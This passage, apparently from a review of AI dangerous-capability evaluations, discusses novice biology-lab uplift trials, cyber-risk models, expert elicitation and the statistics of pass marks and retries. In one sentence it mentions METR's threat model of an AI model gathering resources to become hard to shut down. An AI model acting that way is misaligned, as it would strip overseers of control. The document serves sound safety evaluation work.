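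A better formula for converting bits to probabilities would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds at least a bit but hardly changes the real success rate. Eventually the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, and any formula would give both the same probability. The researchers also left failed guided runs out of the average, since a probability of zero would mean infinitely many bits. This raised the estimated success rates, but they were still too low.

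As with the milestone method, the error makes a false verdict of inability more likely. The procedure is still useful for finding rare behaviour, though it takes a lot of an expert's time. It also copies something a skilled attacker could do. Suppose a person can't do S3 but can recognise a good attempt at it before using it. Given 16 independent attempts by Model A, at least one would be good 81 per cent of the time, and the whole chain would succeed 47 per cent of the time. Discounting the expert's choices makes sense when the question is what the model can do alone, but not when it is what the model could do for an attacker able to make the same choices.

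### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial with human participants measures the person and the model together, so it needs no assumption about how well people choose. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly assigned half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

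Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus) formed the core sequence, and the preregistered main outcome was success at all three. Participants had no instructions beyond the goals and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

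| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

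Five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone and four with language models. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. This advantage was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong's group pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that language models multiply success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The group with language models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group.

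### What the two estimates support

The core-sequence result comes close to answering an evaluator's question of whether a novice with a model can do the whole process. It is evidence that few novices could complete the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that the models made no difference. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that success at all three tasks is so rare that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

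The pooled estimate is more precise because it uses every task, but it measures the effect on single tasks, and the researchers chose the analysis after the fact. If its factor of 1.42 applied independently to each of three necessary tasks, the factor for the sequence would be 2.9, enough to raise 6.6 per cent to 19 per cent. In Hong's own model, the factor for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The data are therefore compatible with a slight harm, no effect or more than a doubling, so the trial does not support an inability argument that cites it as evidence of no uplift.

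The trial also shows the problem with multiplying rates measured across a whole group. In the internet group, the rates for the three core tasks multiply to 1.2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent of people completed all three. In the group with models, the product is 2.0 per cent and the real figure is 5.2. The products are much too low and put the two groups in the wrong order. They are too low partly because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that requirement twice. Leaving that rate out gives 2.2 and 2.8 per cent, which are still far too low. The rest of the gap is probably because people skilled enough to finish one hard task were more likely to finish the other. An evaluator who combines a person's rates with a model's, as in the calculation for the actor, should expect the same problem.

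Hong's core sequence applies an all-must-pass rule to people, but its tasks weren't a continuous chain. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so a participant could fail at cloning and still produce virus. They also supplied the laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain those and carry each result into the next step, so the completion rates may overstate how often an attacker would succeed.

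### Mistakes in the model's share of the work

A common interpretation of the trial is that novices failed because a chatbot can't teach hands-on skills. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. If that were the only reason they failed, better models would change little, because novices would still lack those skills.

In November, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported a reanalysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The reanalysis covered the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before any bench work, participants in this task must complete a purely computational step, choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them.

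The bench work may have been less of an obstacle than the trial's original coding suggested. Of the 77 people in the group with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of these as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 eventually succeeded, which implied a success rate at the bench of 21 per cent. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

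Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many of the failures therefore occurred at a step that a model could in principle do, because it needs no hands-on work. If all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

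They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Apparently nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models, so the evidence that newer models would help more comes from checking their advice, not from watching people use it. Better advice may not improve people's lab work to the same degree. But a developer who cites the 2025 result for a 2026 model is relying on a weakness that the newer model may not have.

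### Whose help to assume

Hong's trial tested one kind of attacker, a beginner working alone. The researchers wanted to know what someone could learn without outside help, so they blocked email and messaging apps and let participants read online forums but not post. Many capability thresholds describe a similar person, as does the main example in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to relying on a beginner's inexperience. They argue that a beginner can learn basic skills such as pipetting or keeping samples sterile in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a protocol in weeks to months. Expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years, but they hold that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The trial's results only partly support them.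 More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected, but fewer than one in five managed the cloning or the virus production. Jia's group, like Rodriguez's, includes SecureBio staff, who build tests of biological risk and might be expected to take the risk seriously.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained scientist might get more out of a model than a novice does, because experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. This could explain why researchers have reported success working alongside AI systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial couldn't test whether experts benefit more, because it admitted only novices. Within that narrow range, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with cell culture.

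Zhang's results suggest that expertise may matter less on some tasks. Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four tests where both groups had scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. People who deferred more to the model tended to score higher. A person who defers to a strong model needs little knowledge of their own as long as the model is right. Expertise should matter most at the steps where models are confidently wrong, as they were about DNA fragments in 2025.

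An organised group could include a specialist for whatever step the model fails. The worked example shows how each assumption affects the verdict. In this table, the beginner can't do any of the steps, the specialist always succeeds at S3 but can't do any other step, and each step goes to the model or one of the available people, whichever is best at it.

| Assumed attacker | Without a model | With Model A | With Model B |
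|---|---|---|---|
| A complete beginner | 0% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| The specialist | 0% | 58% | 0.8% |
| The actor | 3.3% | 6.9% | 62% |
| The actor and the specialist together | 66% | 69% | 66% |

Model A is most dangerous when the specialist uses it, and Model B when the actor does. An evaluator who tested both models only with beginners would find a chance of success below 6 per cent for each and might conclude that neither is dangerous.

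Both models can also look safe if the evaluation assumes the strongest attacker. The actor and the specialist together succeed 66 per cent of the time without any model, so Model A adds three percentage points and Model B adds nothing. If a threshold concerns uplift, as Google DeepMind's does, assuming the most capable attacker gives the most reassuring result. That assumption is cautious only when the threshold concerns what the attacker and the model can do in total. A success rate also leaves out other possible gains, such as needing fewer people or less time. With Model B, the actor reaches 62 per cent without having to find or trust a specialist.

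The verdict on Model B therefore depends on whether there are people who, like the actor, can do everything except S3. Model B passes if the threat model describes only beginners, but the same five scores are a reason for alarm if it includes one competent person with that gap. Testing only the easiest risk models, which Goemans and colleagues set as the minimum, would miss Model B because it is useless to a beginner but decisive for someone much more skilled.

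## Risk models that turn step scores into a probability of harm

The harm that Model A or Model B could cause depends on who uses it, how many such users there are, and how often they would attempt an attack. Subtask scores don't measure the last two, but a risk model includes them. It gives a value to each part of an attack, from the people who might attempt it to the damage they would do.

### From a chance of success to harm per year

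Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Many of them worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management for AI. Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times F \times P \times D$$

N is the number of attackers, F is how many attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. The rules in the previous sections produce at most an estimate of P. Murray and colleagues measure damage in dollars to compare attacks, which leaves out harms such as deaths.

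Suppose that ten people match the actor in the worked example, that each attempts the activity twice a year, and that each success causes $5 million of damage. Using the chances of success when the better of the actor and the model does each step:

| | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 3.3% | 6.9% | 62% |
| Successes per year | 0.66 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
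| Expected harm per year | $3.3 million | $6.9 million | $62 million |

A developer willing to accept at most $10 million of added harm a year would clear Model A, which adds $3.6 million, but not Model B, which adds $59 million.

However, Model A might also attract people who would never have tried alone. A complete beginner succeeds in 5.8 per cent of attempts with Model A and 0.8 per cent with Model B. If Model A led eleven beginners to try twice a year each, it would exceed the $10 million limit. With more than about 110 of them, it would cause more harm than Model B. The verdict therefore depends on how many beginners would try, which no test of the model can measure.

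### What a benchmark score implies about a step

The calculation above uses known success rates for each step. Evaluators usually have only benchmark scores, so someone has to judge what a score implies about a real attack.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware and steals data or money. The step they studied was creating and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

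The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five challenges, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that challenge were the hardest one its AI could solve. The experts estimated alone, discussed their reasons and then estimated again.

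Eleven experts accepted the invitation, but only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreading what was asked. In the remaining answers, the estimated chance of success was 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The experts had worked in two groups, which gave quite different answers. The table shows the range of second estimates for three challenges, before any exclusions.

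| Hardest challenge the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Finding a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Getting past input restrictions | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |

For a challenge that took 244 minutes, Group A's estimates rose to between 55 and 60 per cent. The group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that capture-the-flag challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. The two groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag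 challenges would not resolve this disagreement.

Solve times were also an imperfect measure of difficulty. One Group A expert gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute challenge than for the 42-minute one because the longer one seemed tedious rather than creative.

### A two-step Bayesian network

A Bayesian network extends this reasoning to a whole attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities, each with a probability for every value it could take, and whose arrows show which quantities influence which. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

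Take an invented attack with two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it. The network has a node for the model's underlying ability, which is low or high, with arrows to three other nodes: the result of one benchmark challenge, success at finding the flaw and success at exploiting it. An expert supplies these numbers:

| | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has this ability, before the test | 75% | 25% |
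| Chance that it passes the challenge | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that it finds the flaw | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that it exploits the flaw | 20% | 70% |

A low-ability model completes the attack 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of the time, and a high-ability one 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 per cent. Before the test, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.42, or 12 per cent.

Now suppose the model passes the challenge. If 1,000 models like it took the challenge, 750 would have low ability and 75 of those would pass. The other 250 would have high ability and 200 of those would pass. So 200 of the 275 models that pass, or 73 per cent, would have high ability. The chance of completing the attack rises to 0.73 × 0.42 + 0.27 × 0.02, or 31 per cent. If the model had failed the challenge, the chance would have dropped to about 5 per cent.

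The network also accounts for steps that tend to succeed or fail together. Before the test, the model's average chance of success is 22.5 per cent at the first step and 32.5 per cent at the second. Multiplying these averages would give 7 per cent instead of the network's 12.

The dispute between Groups A and B would show up in the second row of the table. Suppose another expert thinks the challenge is weak evidence about real attacks, and that a low-ability model would pass it half the time. Then 375 low-ability models would pass alongside the 200 high-ability ones, and a pass would raise the chance of a successful attack only to 16 per cent. The first expert, who agrees about everything else, would put the chance at 31 per cent after the same test result.

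### Nine models of cyberattack

The networks in the larger study by Murray and colleagues leave out the ability node. They start from the benchmark result, and experts estimate directly how likely each step is to succeed given that result.

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur sending fraudulent invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from past incidents, government data and industry reports, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving through a network. They left out any tactic whose failure would not clearly stop the attack.

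They considered two dozen benchmarks but used only Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each step of an attack, an expert assumes the previous step worked and the AI can solve challenges up to a given difficulty, then estimates the chance of success. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Experts also estimate how the AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

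Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by a group of about ten criminals. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which came to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

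For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values to estimate yearly harm. It repeats this many times with different experts to produce a range of possible results. Because each run uses a single expert, disagreement among the experts widens the range instead of averaging out.

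The researchers ran the simulation for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that could fully solve both benchmarks. With the 2025 models, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the biggest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical AI. Leading models have improved a lot since then, as the results on AISI's ranges show, so the hypothetical case may now be closer to reality.

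None of the four factors drove the increases in every scenario. In some, AI mainly raised the number of attackers, and in others mainly the chance of success or the damage. A verdict based only on the chance of success could therefore miss much of the added harm.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used the 2025 models. One explanation the simulated experts gave was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the drop to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty, since their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimate without AI.

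This can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If the estimate with AI is 5, 12 and 19, the mean is 12. The most likely value has gone up, but the calculated harm has roughly halved. An evaluator who saw only the result could mistake this for evidence that the AI is harmless.

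### Why experts disagree, and whether it matters

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted far larger increases in risk than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average. The gap in predicted risk came from quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. If three factors were each 70 per cent lower, their product would be 97 per cent lower.

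The human experts also disagreed with each other most about these quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark challenges got harder. This is a serious problem for the method because the worked example showed that changing the number of attackers can reverse a verdict. Some experts seemed to overlook information. One gave a value one-third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

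Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verbal judgement such as "meaningful uplift" doesn't. The pilot supports this, since most of the difference between the groups was traced to one question about capture-the-flag challenges, although finding the source of a disagreement does not settle it.

Test data could narrow some disagreements between experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at a step at 20 per cent, another puts it at 60 per cent, and each estimate counts as ten trials. If evaluators then run 20 real trials and see ten successes, the first expert's estimate becomes (2 + 10)/30, or 40 per cent, and the second's becomes (6 + 10)/30, or 53 per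 cent. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 13. This works only for steps that evaluators can test, and nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage or count the criminals who would use a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Steps that no benchmark covers

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. Murray and colleagues still used them for the social engineering steps, assuming that general ability gives some indication of social engineering ability. The largest increase in their results, for phishing by amateurs, therefore depends partly on benchmarks that contain no phishing. The simulated experts justified this increase by pointing out that existing models can already write personalised emails.

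Other evidence could fill such gaps. Jackson and colleagues, who sketch a network for phishing, cite an experiment in which automated, targeted messages got 54 per cent of recipients to click, as many as messages from human experts did, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. Such a figure is better evidence about a phishing step than results from coding challenges. Jackson and colleagues also suggest using records of real attacks and attempts by testers to get past a model's safeguards. But after reviewing the evidence, they found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

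The structure of the networks can also bias the estimates. Murray and colleagues treat every step as a success or failure and leave out alternative routes, which tends to make attacks look less likely to succeed, as in the milestone method. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. These assumptions make the harm look larger, but nobody knows whether they outweigh the errors in the other direction.

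Researchers also cannot easily check the final numbers, because large AI-enabled attacks are too rare to provide a record for comparison. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a network would have predicted new incidents as they occur. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage, but think the results can help rank risks and show the direction of change.

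### Should developers set a numerical limit?

Even a reliable estimate of harm doesn't give a verdict until someone decides how much harm is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this limit a risk tolerance and define it as a maximum probability and severity of harm. They scored twelve AI companies' safety policies, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining its tolerance. The scorers were from SaferAI, which developed much of the approach they were scoring against.

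Some companies have used numbers, but usually for only part of a risk limit. Jackson and colleagues give several examples. The AI developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling productivity on key cyber tasks, which OpenAI later dropped. xAI's framework defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. Magic's and OpenAI's numbers measure how much a model helps an attacker, while xAI's give the size of a disaster but no maximum acceptable probability.

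Goemans and colleagues oppose numerical limits for now because they think comparing evaluation results with one would suggest a rigour that the field hasn't achieved. They accept that a qualitative limit leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but they consider it more honest. The results from the nine models give this view some support, since estimates for the same scenario differed by more than a factor of ten depending on who made them.

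Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk limit still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, but outsiders can't see that limit. They also argue that an explicit limit makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. These are good reasons to publish a limit, but publishing one doesn't make the risk estimate compared with it any more reliable.

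The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Murray and colleagues want numbers that experts can criticise and improve, but they don't yet want decisions to depend on those numbers. Neither side thinks the limit can be calculated. Goemans and colleagues want the limit to take account of a model's benefits, and Jackson and colleagues describe choosing it as a question for society.

A limit on expected harm can also fail to distinguish rare disasters from steady, smaller losses. A certain loss of $1 million a year and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected loss. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. This would distinguish the two cases, but experts find extreme outcomes especially hard to estimate.

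A limit can still be useful when the estimates are uncertain. In the two-step network, the experts put the chance of a successful attack at 31 and 16 per cent after the model passed the challenge. If the limit were 10 per cent, both estimates would exceed it. If the limit were 20 per cent, the verdict would depend on which expert was right, and a developer could not claim inability by quoting only the lower estimate.

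## Pass marks, number of attempts and sampling error

Risk models take test results, such as a passed challenge, as given. But whether an AI model passes a subtask depends partly on the pass mark, the number of attempts and the computing power allowed for each attempt, all of which the evaluators choose. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict, even if the AI model and the aggregation rule stay the same.

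### Where to set the pass mark

Evaluators can base the pass mark on human performance. An expert mark is the score skilled people achieve on the subtask, and a novice mark is the score people like the attacker achieve without the model. Both depend on the test conditions. The experts in Zhang's study had at most 30 minutes per question, and with more time they would probably have set a higher mark.

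A fixed success rate avoids this problem. METR's main time horizon uses 50 per cent, and AISI uses 80 per cent for one of its measures of cyber ability. The comparison with people then comes from the choice of tasks, which AISI grades by the experience a person would need to complete them, from apprentice level up to ten years. The lowest possible pass mark is one success across all attempts.

Model A's success rate is at least 0.80 on every step other than S3, so under an all-must-pass rule the pass mark for S3 decides the verdict.

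| Pass mark | A reason for choosing it | Does Model A pass S3? | All-must-pass verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | It is the actor's own success rate at S3 | Yes | Capable |
| 0.10 | An attacker could afford about ten tries | Only if equalling the mark counts | Depends on the wording |
| 0.50 | Success is as likely as failure | No | Not capable |

The mark of 0.05 makes sense at S3 because a model that beats it gives the actor some uplift. But using the actor's own rate as the mark at every step would work badly. Model A would fail S4 and S5, where the actor succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the all-must-pass rule would clear it because it is weak at steps where the actor needs no help.

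### One success or reliable success

An attacker may need a step to work once or every time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) measure both in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They calculate the chance of at least one success in the same way as the milestone method does for complete runs. They also calculate the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

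The two measures can be very far apart for the same model:

| Step | Success rate | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at S3 | 0.10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Model B at S1 | 0.30 | 97% | 1 in 170,000 |
| Model A at S5 | 0.80 | almost 100% | 11% |
| Model A at S1 | 0.95 | almost 100% | 60% |

Milletarì and Kundu tested the language model Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks, with and without extra training. The extra training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. With five attempts per task, the difference in the chance of at least one success was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. An evaluator who counted any success as a pass would have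 seen little of the large improvement in the average.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for taking rare successes seriously when attackers can retry cheaply. In one challenge, a model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in only 1.7 per cent of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16 per cent of runs at an average cost of $965 per success. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford these sums. It makes an exception for attacks on a single well-defended target, where one failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route. There, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the cost.

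METR took nearly the opposite position in its 2024 protocol, which averages a model's runs on each task. It accepted that going from 0 to 10 per cent on a task should count for more than going from 70 to 80, but its tasks were mostly routine ones that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time at each of 24 such tasks has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of completing them all in a row, compared with 29 per cent for a model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

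METR's other objection was that an "at least once" threshold is very noisy. The noise makes a wrong verdict more likely, makes it easier to rerun a test until the desired result appears, and makes the evaluation look untrustworthy when the same model gets a lower classification the second time. If two evaluators each gave Model A ten tries at S3 and counted any success as a pass, they would reach different verdicts 45 per cent of the time.

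METR exempted tasks like building a biological weapon, where the concern is whether a model succeeds even once across many parallel attempts. It mostly left these tasks out of its suite, and suggested testing them by giving the model about ten times the usual resources and letting it decide whether to spend them on parallel attempts, retries or one big attempt.

METR and Irregular disagree less than it seems, because they have different activities in mind and could both use the same data. Whether a model meets an "at least once" pass mark depends on how many tries the evaluator happens to make. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would pass 10 per cent of the time with ten tries and 63 per cent of the time with a hundred. It is better to estimate the success rate as precisely as possible and then calculate the chance of at least one success over the number of tries the attacker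 could make.

### What ten failures show

Estimating a low rate takes many attempts. The chance that a model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

The probability that Model A fails S3 ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. An evaluator who ran ten attempts would therefore see a score of zero about one time in three, even though the model can do the step.

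To find what a run of failures rules out, set this probability equal to 5 per cent and solve for p. The solution is the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With ten failures, the bound is 26 per cent. The approximation 3/n works well above about 30 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance that Model A would fail them all at S3 | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
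|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 299 | almost 0 | 1.0% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are strong evidence that a model falls short of a pass mark of 0.50, but almost no evidence that it falls short of 0.05 or 0.10. The usual estimate of the standard error hides this because it uses the observed success rate, so it is exactly zero when every attempt fails. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't establish that the true rate is zero.

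The bound also gives a probable minimum for the expected cost of a success. Irregular wants evaluators to report what they spent before giving up on an unsolved task, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. If n runs cost c dollars each and all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost of a success is probably at least nc/3, a third of the money spent. That minimum is about $3,300 for the first task and 70 cents for the second. Both figures assume that an attacker would run the model no more efficiently than the evaluator did, and Irregular warns that attackers may have better tools and that prices fall over time.

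Some failures should not count. METR's guidelines on eliciting a model's full abilities call a failure, such as a refusal, a crash, an ambiguous instruction, or a wrongly set limit that stops the run early, spurious if it has an easy, general fix. Under the guidelines, evaluators should repair these failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Failures such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept still count. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. If three of the ten failures at S3 were crashes, excluding them leaves seven attempts and raises the upper bound on the success rate from 26 to 35 per cent.

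Repeating one challenge also reveals little about other challenges of the same kind. Suppose that an evaluator tests M tasks N times each, and that the model's true success rates vary from task to task with variance τ². According to Milletarì and Kundu, the variance of the average score is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{MN}$$

More runs per task shrink only the term that contains N. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. A developer who made that mistake would be far too confident that a model's average score was below a pass mark.

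### How errors add up across subtasks

Errors on single subtasks combine differently under different rules. Suppose a model can't do any of five subtasks but has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each one. Under an any-pass rule, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent.

An all-must-pass rule risks missing a capable model. A model that succeeds on 15 per cent of its tries at a step has an 80 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries. If one success in ten counts as a pass and the model has the same success rate at all five steps, it has only a 33 per cent chance (0.80⁵) of passing them all.

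Both figures assume that errors on different subtasks are independent. If they always occurred together, the any-pass rule would have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and the all-must-pass rule would detect 80 per cent of capable models. In the worst cases, the false alarm rate could reach 25 per cent and detection could fall to zero. Real errors probably overlap to some extent, because one poorly designed agent program or one tendency to refuse can distort the results of every subtask.

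Statisticians call an any-pass rule a union-intersection test. The null hypothesis is that the model can do none of the subtasks, and strong evidence on any one of them is enough to reject it. An all-must-pass rule is an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that there is at least one subtask the model can't do, and rejecting it requires strong evidence on every subtask.

Drug trials use both designs. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls each measured outcome an endpoint. A burn treatment might count as effective if it either speeds up healing or reduces scarring. If each endpoint has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5 per cent with two independent endpoints and about 22 per cent with ten. The guide therefore requires a stricter test for each endpoint. The simplest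 correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted overall false positive rate among the endpoints. For five subtasks, a 1 per cent false positive rate on each keeps the overall rate just under 5 per cent.

A migraine drug, by contrast, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it makes effective drugs harder to detect. If a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each effect and the two results are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of detecting both. The FDA advises caution about requiring more than two such endpoints, and an all-must-pass rule over five steps requires five passes.

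The guide also rejects compensating with a looser test for each endpoint. If a drug did nothing for either symptom, two independent tests, each with a 16 per cent false positive rate, would wrongly approve it only 2.5 per cent of the time. But if the drug did relieve pain, the rate of wrong approvals could rise to 16 per cent, since only the test for the other symptom would be left to prevent approval.

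These rules can't be copied directly into an inability argument, because a drug company has to prove that a drug works, whereas the developer has to prove that a model can't do something. Failure at any one necessary step is enough to show inability, so requiring the model to pass all five gives the developer five chances to clear a capable model by luck, which is the same problem as with the burn treatment. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing inability and the errors are independent, the overall chance is up to 23 per cent.

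The Bonferroni correction would again cut the permitted error to 1 per cent per step. With a pass mark of 0.10, the evaluator would then need 44 failures in a row at a step instead of 29. An evaluator who named S3 as the bottleneck before testing and relied on S3 alone would not need the correction.

### Three readings of one model

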